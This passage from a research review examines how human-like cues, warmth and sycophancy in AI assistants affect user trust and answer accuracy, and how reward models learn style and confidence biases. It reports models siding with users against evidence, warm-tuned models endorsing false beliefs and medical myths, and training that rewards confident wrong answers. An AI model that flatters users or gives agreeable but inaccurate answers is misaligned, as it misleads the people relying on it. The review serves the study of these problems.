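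Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, showed 536 people in China a video about the risks of poor sleep. The video had two versions, in which an animated presenter labelled "AI-generated" gave the same facts and advice. The versions differed in the presenter's realism, gestures and wording, and in length. The more human-like presenter gave viewers a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of being with someone. It had no significant direct effect on trust in the information, only an indirect effect that the researchers calculated from a chain of viewers' ratings.

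In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025) showed 165 adults over 40 two short videos of a hospital avatar. The avatar, an animated figure in a nurse's uniform, answered spoken questions about hip surgery and delirium. Viewers then rated from 0 to 6 how much various features added to their trust.

| Feature | Average rating |
|---|---|
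| Answers also shown as text | 4.42 |
| Hospital background | 4.01 |
| Information from the hospital's brochures | 3.89 |
| Hospital logo | 3.52 |
| Nurse's uniform | 3.43 |

Boumans and colleagues conclude that such features have a positive effect on trust, but every viewer saw the same avatar, so the researchers could not compare it with a version without the uniform or the logo. Ratings like these reflect what people believe influences them, and those beliefs may be wrong, as they may be about privacy policies on websites. Viewers gave the highest rating to plain text, the least human feature on the list, and the researchers suggest that it helped people follow the speech.

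### Human-like design in different countries

Most of these experiments took place in one country. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people spent about four minutes chatting with GPT-4o on everyday topics such as food, then described what had made it seem human or not.

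About a third of them (32%) mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it responded. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, yet 75% rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious when asked in a questionnaire. The question itself may have suggested the idea, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot not to claim a body or emotions. None of these experiments tested whether such claims would raise trust.

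The second study tested four versions of the chatbot with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. One change replaced a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery with a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal wording and uneven response times. Another made the chatbot warmer and more sociable. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale with both changes, and 0.20 points more with only the first.

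People then played a trust game, in which they chose how many points to entrust to the chatbot. The amounts they entrusted to the most and least human-like versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations. With about 600 players per version, an effect much larger than 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely. Everett and colleagues give reasons why trust games may be a poor measure of whether people believe an AI system's answers. But human-like design also did not significantly raise stated trust across the whole sample or make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent.

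Human-like design led people to send more messages (0.25 standard deviations). The chatbot also wrote more in those conversations, which may have prolonged the exchanges. A company could therefore gain from a human-like design even if the design didn't change trust.

The effects seemed to differ between countries. In Brazil, human-like design raised people's stated trust in the AI, their willingness to use it again and their sense of it as a friend. In Japan, the version with the name, face and informal delivery but no added warmth lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people familiar with human-like machines may notice inauthentic behaviour more readily.

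These differences are still only a hypothesis. The researchers tested each version on about 100 people per country and made 108 country-level estimates, covering six outcomes, three versions and six countries. If the design had no effect anywhere, about five of these estimates would still look significant by chance. According to the paper's summary, human-like design made the chatbot seem more human in all the countries, but for the most human-like version, the increase was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. The lack of a clear effect on trust in Egypt, India and Japan may simply mean that the design did not make the chatbot seem more human there.

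### Why human-likeness goes with trust

Four of the experiments assigned people to versions that were either more or less human-like, and measured both perceived human-likeness and trust. The cues changed perceived human-likeness more consistently than trust.

| Experiment | Added cues | Perceived human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues | Name, gender and voice | 0.65 standard deviations higher | Calmer in a crash, but stated trust not significantly higher |
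| Cohn and colleagues (2024) | Speech | Less than 1 point higher out of 25 | Answers rated more accurate, but assistant not rated more trustworthy |
| Reani and colleagues | Photo, name and friendly style | 0.57 points higher out of 7 | No significant difference |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, emoji face, informal delivery and warmth | 0.39 points higher out of 5 | No significant difference |

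People who see an assistant as more human usually trust it more. In the study by Reani and colleagues, perceived human-likeness correlated at .39 with cognitive trust and .59 with affective trust. In the 2024 study by Cohn and colleagues, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with about 30% higher odds of a better trust rating. These findings come from comparing different people, not different designs, so they don't show that adding a face would raise trust, even if it made the assistant seem more human.

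Suppose half of users are AI enthusiasts, who rate an assistant 5 out of 7 for both human-likeness and trust, and half are sceptics, who rate it 3 for both. When a designer adds a face, everyone's rating for human-likeness rises by half a point, but nobody's trust changes. Across all the ratings, with and without the face, human-likeness and trust still correlate at .97, even though the face had no effect on trust.

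Mediation analysis, a common method for tracing how one thing affects another, can make this worse. In this example, it multiplies the face's effect on human-likeness (0.5 points) by the increase in trust that goes with each point of human-likeness among people who saw the same version (1 point). The face would then appear to raise trust by 0.5 points through human-likeness and lower it by 0.5 points in some other way. A paper that reported only the first of these, the indirect effect, would give readers the impression that faces raise trust.

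Reani and colleagues state in their summary that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust. Their evidence is the link between people's ratings; the designs themselves made no significant difference to trust. Even in the ratings, people who saw the adviser as more human thought its recommendation slightly riskier overall. Huo and colleagues base their indirect effect on a similar chain of links, but they say plainly that it cannot establish causation.

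The experiment with David does not rule out the link either. If human-likeness were the whole cause of affective trust, each point of human-likeness would add about 0.41 points of trust, based on the reported figures. The most human-like adviser scored 0.57 points higher for human-likeness than the most machine-like one, so it should have gained about 0.24 points of trust out of 7. An experiment with about 157 people per version would miss a difference that small about half the time. The study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had larger groups, so it is better evidence that any average effect is small.

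The correlation between perceived human-likeness and trust has several likely sources besides people's general attitude to AI. One is the assistant's behaviour. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, which covered more than 2,000 conversations, that warmth and cognitive empathy (grasping the user's point of view) predicted both perceived human-likeness and trust. Competence predicted only trust. An assistant that understands a question well may therefore seem both more human and more trustworthy, without either impression causing the other. The questionnaires used to measure human-likeness and trust can also overlap. Cohn and colleagues (2024) included a competence rating in their human-likeness score, and competence is part of what people mean by trust.

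Human-likeness may also be associated with only one kind of trust. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an AI panel beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The panel displayed either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. Some versions also gave a short reason for the output. The versions did not differ in name, face or voice.

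Displaying three functions made the assistant seem able to do more. This was the only main effect that remained significant after the researchers corrected for running 12 tests, any of which could look significant by chance. Three functions also seemed to make the assistant look slightly more intelligent (p = .043), but not significantly so after the correction. Even a visible fact-checking function did not reliably make people think the assistant was more competent.

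Mao and colleagues measured three kinds of trust separately: whether the assistant seemed competent, whether it seemed honest and principled, and whether it seemed to be on the user's side. Among people who found it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human-like were more likely to think it was on their side, but not reliably more likely to think it was competent or principled. This is also a correlation, but it illustrates why a single score that combines different kinds of trust is ambiguous.

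### Acceptance of wrong answers

None of these experiments shows that a name, face, voice or the word "I" makes people accept more wrong answers. They measured ratings, heart rates, points in a game and willingness to follow hypothetical advice. The investment advice had no right answer, so following Alex was not an error. Cohn and colleagues came closest by asking participants to rate the accuracy of particular answers, but did not test whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones.

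If people acted on the higher accuracy ratings they give spoken answers, they would probably accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. A voice that sounded hesitant when the model was unsure could be informative, but because it expressed doubt, not because it sounded human.

The studies that found no effect also have limits. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied short text conversations about everyday matters, and they caution that people might respond differently when seeking medical or financial advice or when talking to an assistant by voice. None of the experiments followed people who used the same named assistant for months.

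## Warm and agreeable personas

Giving an assistant a name or a face does not change its answers, but making it friendlier changes their wording, which can also change their content. Warmth is the degree to which that wording leads users to infer friendliness and good intent. It could make users' trust less well calibrated, both by making them more willing to accept answers and by making the answers less accurate.

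In one experiment, people seemed to accept more answers from a warm chatbot, though the results are borderline. In a larger study, models retrained to sound warm made more errors, but later work attributes much of the increase to the retraining itself. The firmest finding about trust is that it increases when an assistant is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users at the expense of accuracy.

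### How much trust warmth adds

According to the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology, people judge others mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they are able). *Personalized to Persuade* cites research in which warmth influenced trust in AI more than competence did. Kadambi and colleagues found that competence mattered more. In their study, 58 of the 115 participants chatted with a Gemini model prompted to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. The other 57 saw different levels of empathy.

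In one study, raising competence from minimal to maximal added 2.3 points to trust on a 7-point scale, and raising warmth added 0.6. Nearly all of the gain from warmth (0.54 points) came between the minimal and medium levels, so an assistant that is already fairly friendly may gain little trust by becoming friendlier. The participants, who were mostly about 20 years old, only gave ratings, so the study does not show whether they would have accepted more wrong answers.

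### A warm chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly tested whether people accept a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and three of its answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button for a Google search or visit any other site. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

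About half of the participants got a neutral chatbot and the rest got a warm one. The warm chatbot's opening answers were rewrites of the neutral ones that kept the same facts but added emojis, emotional words, the greeting "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. Every participant saw both right and wrong answers.

The table converts the paper's regression results into rates. These rates are for a participant who was average on everything else the researchers measured and who got a wrong first answer from the chatbot.

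| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 35% | 53% |
| Discriminability, d′ | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Response bias, c | −0.15 | −0.57 |

Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with the chatbot, both when it was wrong (a log-odds increase of 0.72, p = .030) and when it was right (0.66, p = .057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers because only that result was significant at the .05 level. But the two estimates are nearly equal, so they don't suggest that warmth increases agreement more when the chatbot is wrong. Warmth seems to be an uninformative cue that makes people more likely to agree overall (response bias) and leaves their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discernment) about the same.

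Even that conclusion is tentative. When all the answers were analyzed together, the effect of warmth was smaller and not significant (0.47, p = .077). The regressions also adjust for ratings that participants gave after seeing each answer, such as how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. If warmth changed those ratings, the adjustment could hide or distort part of the effect of warmth. But participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one), so a colder one might have produced a larger difference.

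Warmth did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy, even on questions where the chatbot was wrong (−0.29, p = .347). Each question had three wrong options, so some people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer would otherwise have picked a different wrong one. The answer to one question, about the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, is also debatable. The researchers counted 2009 as correct and 2000 as the chatbot's error, but their appendix contains support for 2000.

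Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website for every question and 63 for none. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor whether it was right significantly affected checking, so people did not aim their checks at its errors. Opening more ordinary websites was not associated with better accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people stopped after finding one page that agreed with the chatbot.

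Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking. Participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 93% lower odds of opening an ordinary website. Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing attitudes drive the decision to check. However, they measured trust after the task, when people who had checked might already have found errors and lost trust. Participants behaved consistently from one question to the next, which suggests a personal tendency but does not show that trust is the cause. The participants may also be unusual, since most people who began the survey left when asked to install the tracking extension.

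Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they had decided what to trust, and four of those gave it as a reason to trust the chatbot less. The researchers infer that warmth affects trust without people noticing, but the same responses could also mean that warmth has only a weak effect.

### The extroverted financial adviser

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) report that people preferred a cheerful, extroverted adviser to a conscientious one, even though the extroverted adviser gave them worse guidance. Participants played an investor with set preferences, discussed four companies with an adviser built on a small Llama model, and ranked the companies as investments. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's. Each of the 31 participants in the analysis tried both advisers.

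Rankings made with the extroverted adviser correlated less closely with the expert's than those made with the conscientious one (average correlations of 0.12 and 0.26). Participants were still more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 compared with 4.89 out of 7, p = .005).

The results are weaker than later papers often suggest when they cite this study as proof that people trust a friendly adviser more despite worse advice. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in guidance. By a rough calculation, two sets of 31 random rankings of four companies would differ by this much about a third of the time. Trust in the advisers' competence was almost the same, as was emotional trust, meaning how content people felt to rely on the adviser. Emotional trust was higher for the extroverted adviser only among participants whose preferences both advisers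 had identified reasonably well (5.24 compared with 4.71, p = .034). This was one of 14 comparisons.

In the transcripts, the extroverted adviser used more positive words and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain language and gave a more balanced picture. The researchers had told the model only which personality to adopt, but this changed which facts the investor heard. If the guidance really was worse, this difference is a likely reason.

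### Assistants that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied agreement and warmth separately. They first measured how often 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

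Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or critical. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed ratings on a 7-point scale.

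| | Written reply | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, participants trusted the sycophantic models 6% to 9% more, rated their quality about 9% to 15% higher, and were 13% more willing to return to them. They often described these models as "objective" or "fair". In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after critical ones.

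The experiment with written replies also varied their style between warm and human-like and neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect of its own on any rating or judgement. Its only detectable effect was that sycophancy raised trust in the AI's integrity less when the replies were warm. Agreement mattered much more than tone in this setting, so a company could make an assistant sound less gushing without removing the agreement that raises trust in it.

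Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version for comparison, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people giving lower ratings to an assistant that criticised them. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the right, so the higher trust in the sycophantic assistant was not necessarily misplaced. The case for misplaced trust is clearer in the forum conflicts, where the sycophantic reply contradicted the community's verdict.

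In the third experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but sycophantic replies swayed their view of the conflict about equally either way. The cross-cultural study of moral advice described by Everett and colleagues found the same gap between stated trust and influence.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with an AI that was objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or left at its default behaviour. They trusted the objective version less than the default (3.73 compared with 4.26) and were less satisfied with it (3.76 compared with 4.41). The default scored highest on both averages, so extra sycophancy brought no further gain, but according to the paper the default was already quite sycophantic.

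Trust may even peak at a moderate level of agreement. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies, ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic, about personal and work conflicts. They recognised the increasing sycophancy, but their trust and ratings of competence did not rise steadily with it. The paper suggests that moderate validation makes an AI seem polite and still capable of analysis. Together with the results for warmth, this suggests that people penalise a cold or critical assistant more than they reward an effusive one.

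### Retraining models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied how warmth affects a model's answers rather than how users respond to it. They expected warmth to make the answers worse because people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, and a model that learns warm language from human writing might also learn to accommodate people.

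The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and facts. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning. To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used human ratings and a score based on how much more probable a text is after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said".

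The original and warm models then answered questions from four test sets. In some versions, the user added a remark about their feelings, or a false belief such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was than the original models', in percentage points.

| Questions | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
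| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |
| All four sets, average | 7.43 |
| User expresses admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Errors rose from those rates by an average of about 60% in relative terms. In a summary with the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) reports that most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one said it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

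The figure for false beliefs compares warm and original models when both were given the false belief, so it includes errors that the warm models would have made without it. In the same analysis, the difference was 6.8 points when prompts contained neither a false belief nor an emotional remark. Warmth therefore added roughly 4 points of sycophancy on top of a general loss of accuracy.

According to the paper's abstract, error rates were 10 to 30 points higher. The average increase was below 10 points on all four test sets, so that range can describe only some models in some conditions. The average of 7.43 points is the better summary.

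### Warmth or retraining?

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter (an average of 734 characters, compared with 877), and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warmth from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

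The most important check was to retrain three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Since the conversations were the same, tone clearly made a difference. But a direct, concise style could itself improve accuracy and mask some damage from retraining. Ruling this out would require retraining a model on the same conversations in their original tone.

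Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, did so with three other models and 15,870 conversations from the same source. The table shows each model's average score across TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, calculated from the paper's results.

| | Before retraining | Retrained, original tone | Retrained, warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
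| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

Retraining the models in their original tone lowered their scores by 4 to 9 points. With a warm tone, two of the models scored another point or two lower, while the third scored higher than it had with the original tone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop came mainly from the mismatch between casual conversations and factual test questions, not from warmth.

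Differences in models, training data and test format may explain why the two studies reached different results. Ibrahim and colleagues tested cold retraining only on Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, and their results suggest that retraining harms small models more. Shi and colleagues used two models with only about 8 billion parameters and a training set ten times as large, so retraining could have done more general damage. They also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, in which a model cannot give the vague or flattering replies that it can in free text.

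Their sycophancy test also could not have shown much of an increase, because the three models gave non-sycophantic answers only 4% to 6% of the time before any retraining. The finding that warm models give in more often to false beliefs therefore remains largely unchallenged.

Prompting is another way to separate the two causes, because it leaves the model itself unchanged. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm, accuracy still tended to fall, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than after retraining. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the same kind of instruction, and its score on TriviaQA dropped from 73% to 62%, a loss that retraining cannot explain. With Llama, the instruction lowered the score on a test of medical reasoning from 43% to 22% but raised the score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt encouraged the model to work step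 by step. Warmth can reduce accuracy, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the task.

### The two effects combined

Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and its users accept 35% of wrong answers, the rate estimated for the neutral chatbot. They accept about 7 errors. If warmth only raised the acceptance rate to 53%, the estimate for the warm chatbot, they would accept between 10 and 11. If it only raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points, they would accept just under 10. With both changes, they would accept between 14 and 15, about twice the original number.

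This calculation combines two studies that used different models and questions, and both of its inputs are uncertain. The increase in errors probably includes some damage from retraining, and the increase in acceptance comes from a single experiment. The calculation still illustrates why testing only models or only users would understate the problem, since a modest rise in errors and a modest rise in acceptance could together double the number of mistakes users accept.

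### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Ibrahim and colleagues tested only one method of retraining models to be warm, on models that are now old, and they do not claim that every method would have this drawback. Companies train an assistant's character with more elaborate techniques. The researchers think their results could overstate the risk in real products, where people may rarely combine a factual question with a personal disclosure. The results could also understate it, since companion apps may train on far more emotional conversations. Commercial assistants can develop the problem too. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT for being sycophantic.

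They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly during training and including examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Shi and colleagues tried something similar with 4,803 examples chosen to match the tasks in their tests. One version had warm replies throughout, while the other had direct replies for mathematics and law, firm ones for questions that invite sycophancy, professional ones for medicine and safety, and warm ones for emotional support.

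The uniformly warm version and the varied-tone version both did far less harm than retraining on general conversations. Llama's scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA did not change with the uniformly warm version. But on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs, that version lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. With the varied tone, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. So matching the training data to the task protected factual recall, while honesty under pressure depended more on when the model was warm.

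The varied tone also made Llama less sycophantic, but its share of non-sycophantic answers rose only from about 4% to 10%. Its score for writing code fell by 11 points. The examples came largely from the training portions of datasets like those in the tests, so the models had already trained on similar questions. The results show that a model can learn to be warm with little loss on familiar kinds of question, but they don't yet show that it will stay accurate when an upset user insists on something false.

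## Whether AI companies compete on trust-raising cues

If making an assistant warmer can cost it accuracy, a company needs some reason to do it. Competition for users could be one. The argument that companies compete on trust-raising cues rests on four claims:

1. Users can see how an assistant presents its answers more easily than they can see how accurate it is.
2. Users therefore choose assistants partly by presentation.
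3. Developers learn what users choose and change their models and products to match.
4. Some of these changes make people trust answers more than their accuracy warrants.

The first claim is well supported for single answers. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were barely better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The claim is weaker for whole products, because people who use an assistant for months run into its errors and can read about its test results. The second and third claims are about the market, so they need a different kind of evidence. The fourth depends on the cue, since explanations and agreement raise trust or acceptance but names and faces mostly don't. All four could be true without companies wanting users to believe wrong answers.

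### How users trade ability against style

The best test of the second claim comes from Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft by an economist. Caoui used votes from LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, cast in the summer of 2024 and in the spring and summer of 2025. The analysis assumes that a voter picks the answer with the higher utility, or value to that voter:

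utility = tastes × features of the answer + tastes × abilities of the model + unexplained quality + chance

The features include length, formatting and tone. The main measure of ability is an index of benchmark scores from 0 to 100. Unlike style control, which gives every voter the same weights, this method lets tastes vary between people and between prompts. It also puts ability and style on one scale, so we can estimate how many benchmark points a table or a cheerful tone is worth.

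The table below converts Caoui's estimates into the chance that an answer beats an otherwise identical one, for a voter with average tastes who picks one of the two. The first column comes from the simplest version of the analysis, and the second from a version in which tastes vary.

| Difference between the answers | Same tastes for everyone | Tastes vary by person and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores 10 points higher on the ability index | 58% | 58% |
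| One standard deviation longer | 52% | 67% |
| Contains a table | 57% | 55% |
| One standard deviation more bold text | 52% | 53% |
| Contains emoji | 53% | 52% |
| Positive tone instead of neutral | 54% | 51% |
| Tentative wording instead of neutral | 45% | 45% |
| Assertive wording instead of neutral | 47% | 49% |

Voters clearly reward some features of presentation, but differences in ability can affect votes more, because models in the benchmark data score anywhere from 8 to 73 on the index. A 30-point lead would win about 74% of votes. The estimate for length is hard to interpret because it varies so much between versions of the analysis. Caoui also warns that longer answers may win because they are more complete.

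The result for tentative wording is more troubling. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judge a model's answers better when it admits doubt where it is unsure, but voters penalise tentative wording about as much as a loss of 6 points on the ability index. Some of the penalty may be fair, because Caoui's tentative category includes answers that say "I don't know", which may be less useful. But a company that added honest doubt to its answers would probably still lose some votes. Voters also liked assertive answers slightly less than neutral ones.

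Caoui then estimated that the value users got from the available models rose between July 2024 and July 2025 by 38% if they pick the best model for each prompt, and by 54% if they stick with one company. To separate ability from style, Caoui recalculated the gain as if the 2025 models had kept the average style of the 2024 ones. Ability accounted for 61% of the gain in the first case and 58% in the second. For coding, ability accounted for about 70%. For practical guidance, such as how-to advice, style accounted for 44% to 47%, and users may find errors in such advice harder to notice than in code that fails to run.

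These shares support a moderate form of the second claim, that people choose mainly by ability but also substantially by style. They come from arena users, who are more technical than most people and can switch freely, and their votes show liking rather than trust. Some of the gain from style surely reflects real usefulness, since voters valued tables when they wanted information or guidance but not when they wanted help with writing.

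### Whether answers have moved towards what voters like

On average, answers changed as they would if developers were responding to these tastes. Between the two periods in Caoui's data, the average answer doubled in length, and the number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18 and bullet points from 5 to 14.5. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%, and tentative answers became less common.

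Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta used more upbeat language, while the tone of Anthropic's models hardly changed. Anthropic's answers stayed comparatively short and rarely contained tables, and their vocabulary became more complex as OpenAI's became simpler. Competition may push companies towards a popular style, but evidently not strongly enough to force them all to adopt it.

### How training picks up a taste for formatting

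Answers can drift towards a style without anyone at a company choosing it. Developers have people, or another AI model, pick the better of two answers, and train a reward model to give the chosen answers higher scores. The reward model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as the arenas, with a score for each answer instead of a strength for each model. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. The reward model learns only from the choices, not the reasons for them, so if the chosen answers contain more bold text, it can fit the data by giving bold text a higher score.

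A reward model can learn to favour formatting from very little data. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) started with a reward model that favoured lists in 51% of pairs that were identical except for the list. Adding pairs that rewarded lists, amounting to 0.7% of the training data, raised this to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs rewarding bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Language models trained with these rewards then used more lists and bold text. The paper's explanation is that a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content, so training changes the formatting first.

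A reward model's preferences depend on whose judgments it learns from. In the same paper, GPT-4 preferred the version with emoji in 87% of pairs, but people voting in an arena showed no preference for them. Developers who use an AI model as the judge may be training assistants to suit that model's preferences instead of their users'.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then asked people and four reward models to choose between the versions. The reward models chose the more structured version, such as a list, 89.5% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the rewritten pairs, so people liked the structured versions nearly as much. In the reward models' training data, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure.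 Those were different answers, so the gap between 65.5% and 89.5% doesn't show that training amplified a mild human preference.

The disagreement was much larger for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. Reward models tended to prefer answers full of technical terms or broad, unspecific claims, and people tended not to. Three commercial assistants that the study tested as judges picked the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Each comparison with people covered only 100 pairs. If the pattern holds, some of the polish and flattery in AI answers comes from using a poor substitute for users' opinions rather than from competition for users, who don't particularly want it.

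Newer reward models still have the problem. For *BiasReducer* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues collected arena votes in which people had preferred the shorter and plainer answer. Five reward models agreed with those people between 20% and 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had selected cases in which the style cues favoured the answer people rejected, so these rates don't measure how often reward models err in general. Adjusting only the last layer of each reward model raised the average agreement from 33% to about 51%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a more complete fix for the bias towards bold text and lists. An ordinary reward model favoured bold text in 89% of pairs and lists in 92.5%, and the paper's method brought both rates close to 50%. Its set-up follows *From Lists to Emojis*, so it is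 not independent evidence of how common the bias is.

Some preference data has no strong bias. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and sentiment and politeness had little influence on their own. How much a reward model learns to favour formatting and friendliness therefore depends on which data the developer uses and who or what judged the answers.

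### Confident wording and fixes that backfire

Confidence affects trust more than bold text does, and it also earns higher scores from reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models the same wrong answer in two forms, one stated plainly and one beginning "I'm not entirely sure". All five tended to score the plain version higher. When the researchers added the same phrase to right answers, the reward models' accuracy at picking right answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to stop expressing doubt, even when the doubt is useful. Arena votes reinforce this effect, because voters also favour confident answers.

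The same study also shows developers working against a bias towards long answers. An older reward model favoured them on maths problems, but several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had filtered the training data to remove the bias. The correction went too far, and the newer models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one.

Correcting one bias can also increase another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a length penalty that subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every hundred tokens. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confidently worded and less accurate on trivia questions. Multiple-choice scores stayed the same. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers'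 explanation is that length and confidence both raise an answer's score, so when longer answers no longer score better, training increases confidence more.

They then examined 30 published works on fixing biases in preference training. None reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. The training experiment used one small model, so it's unclear how often this happens in commercial products. But it shows how a developer trying to make answers less padded could end up with an assistant that sounds more confident and is wrong more often.

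Written principles against sycophancy do not necessarily prevent it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model judged answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those judgements still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Adding a penalty for sycophancy made the resulting assistants' feedback on a text depend much less on whether the user said they liked it.

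### Tuning for a leaderboard

Training usually shapes style indirectly, but a leaderboard based on votes gives developers a reason to pursue popular answers on purpose. Companies quote their arena rank when they launch a model, and the press reports it.

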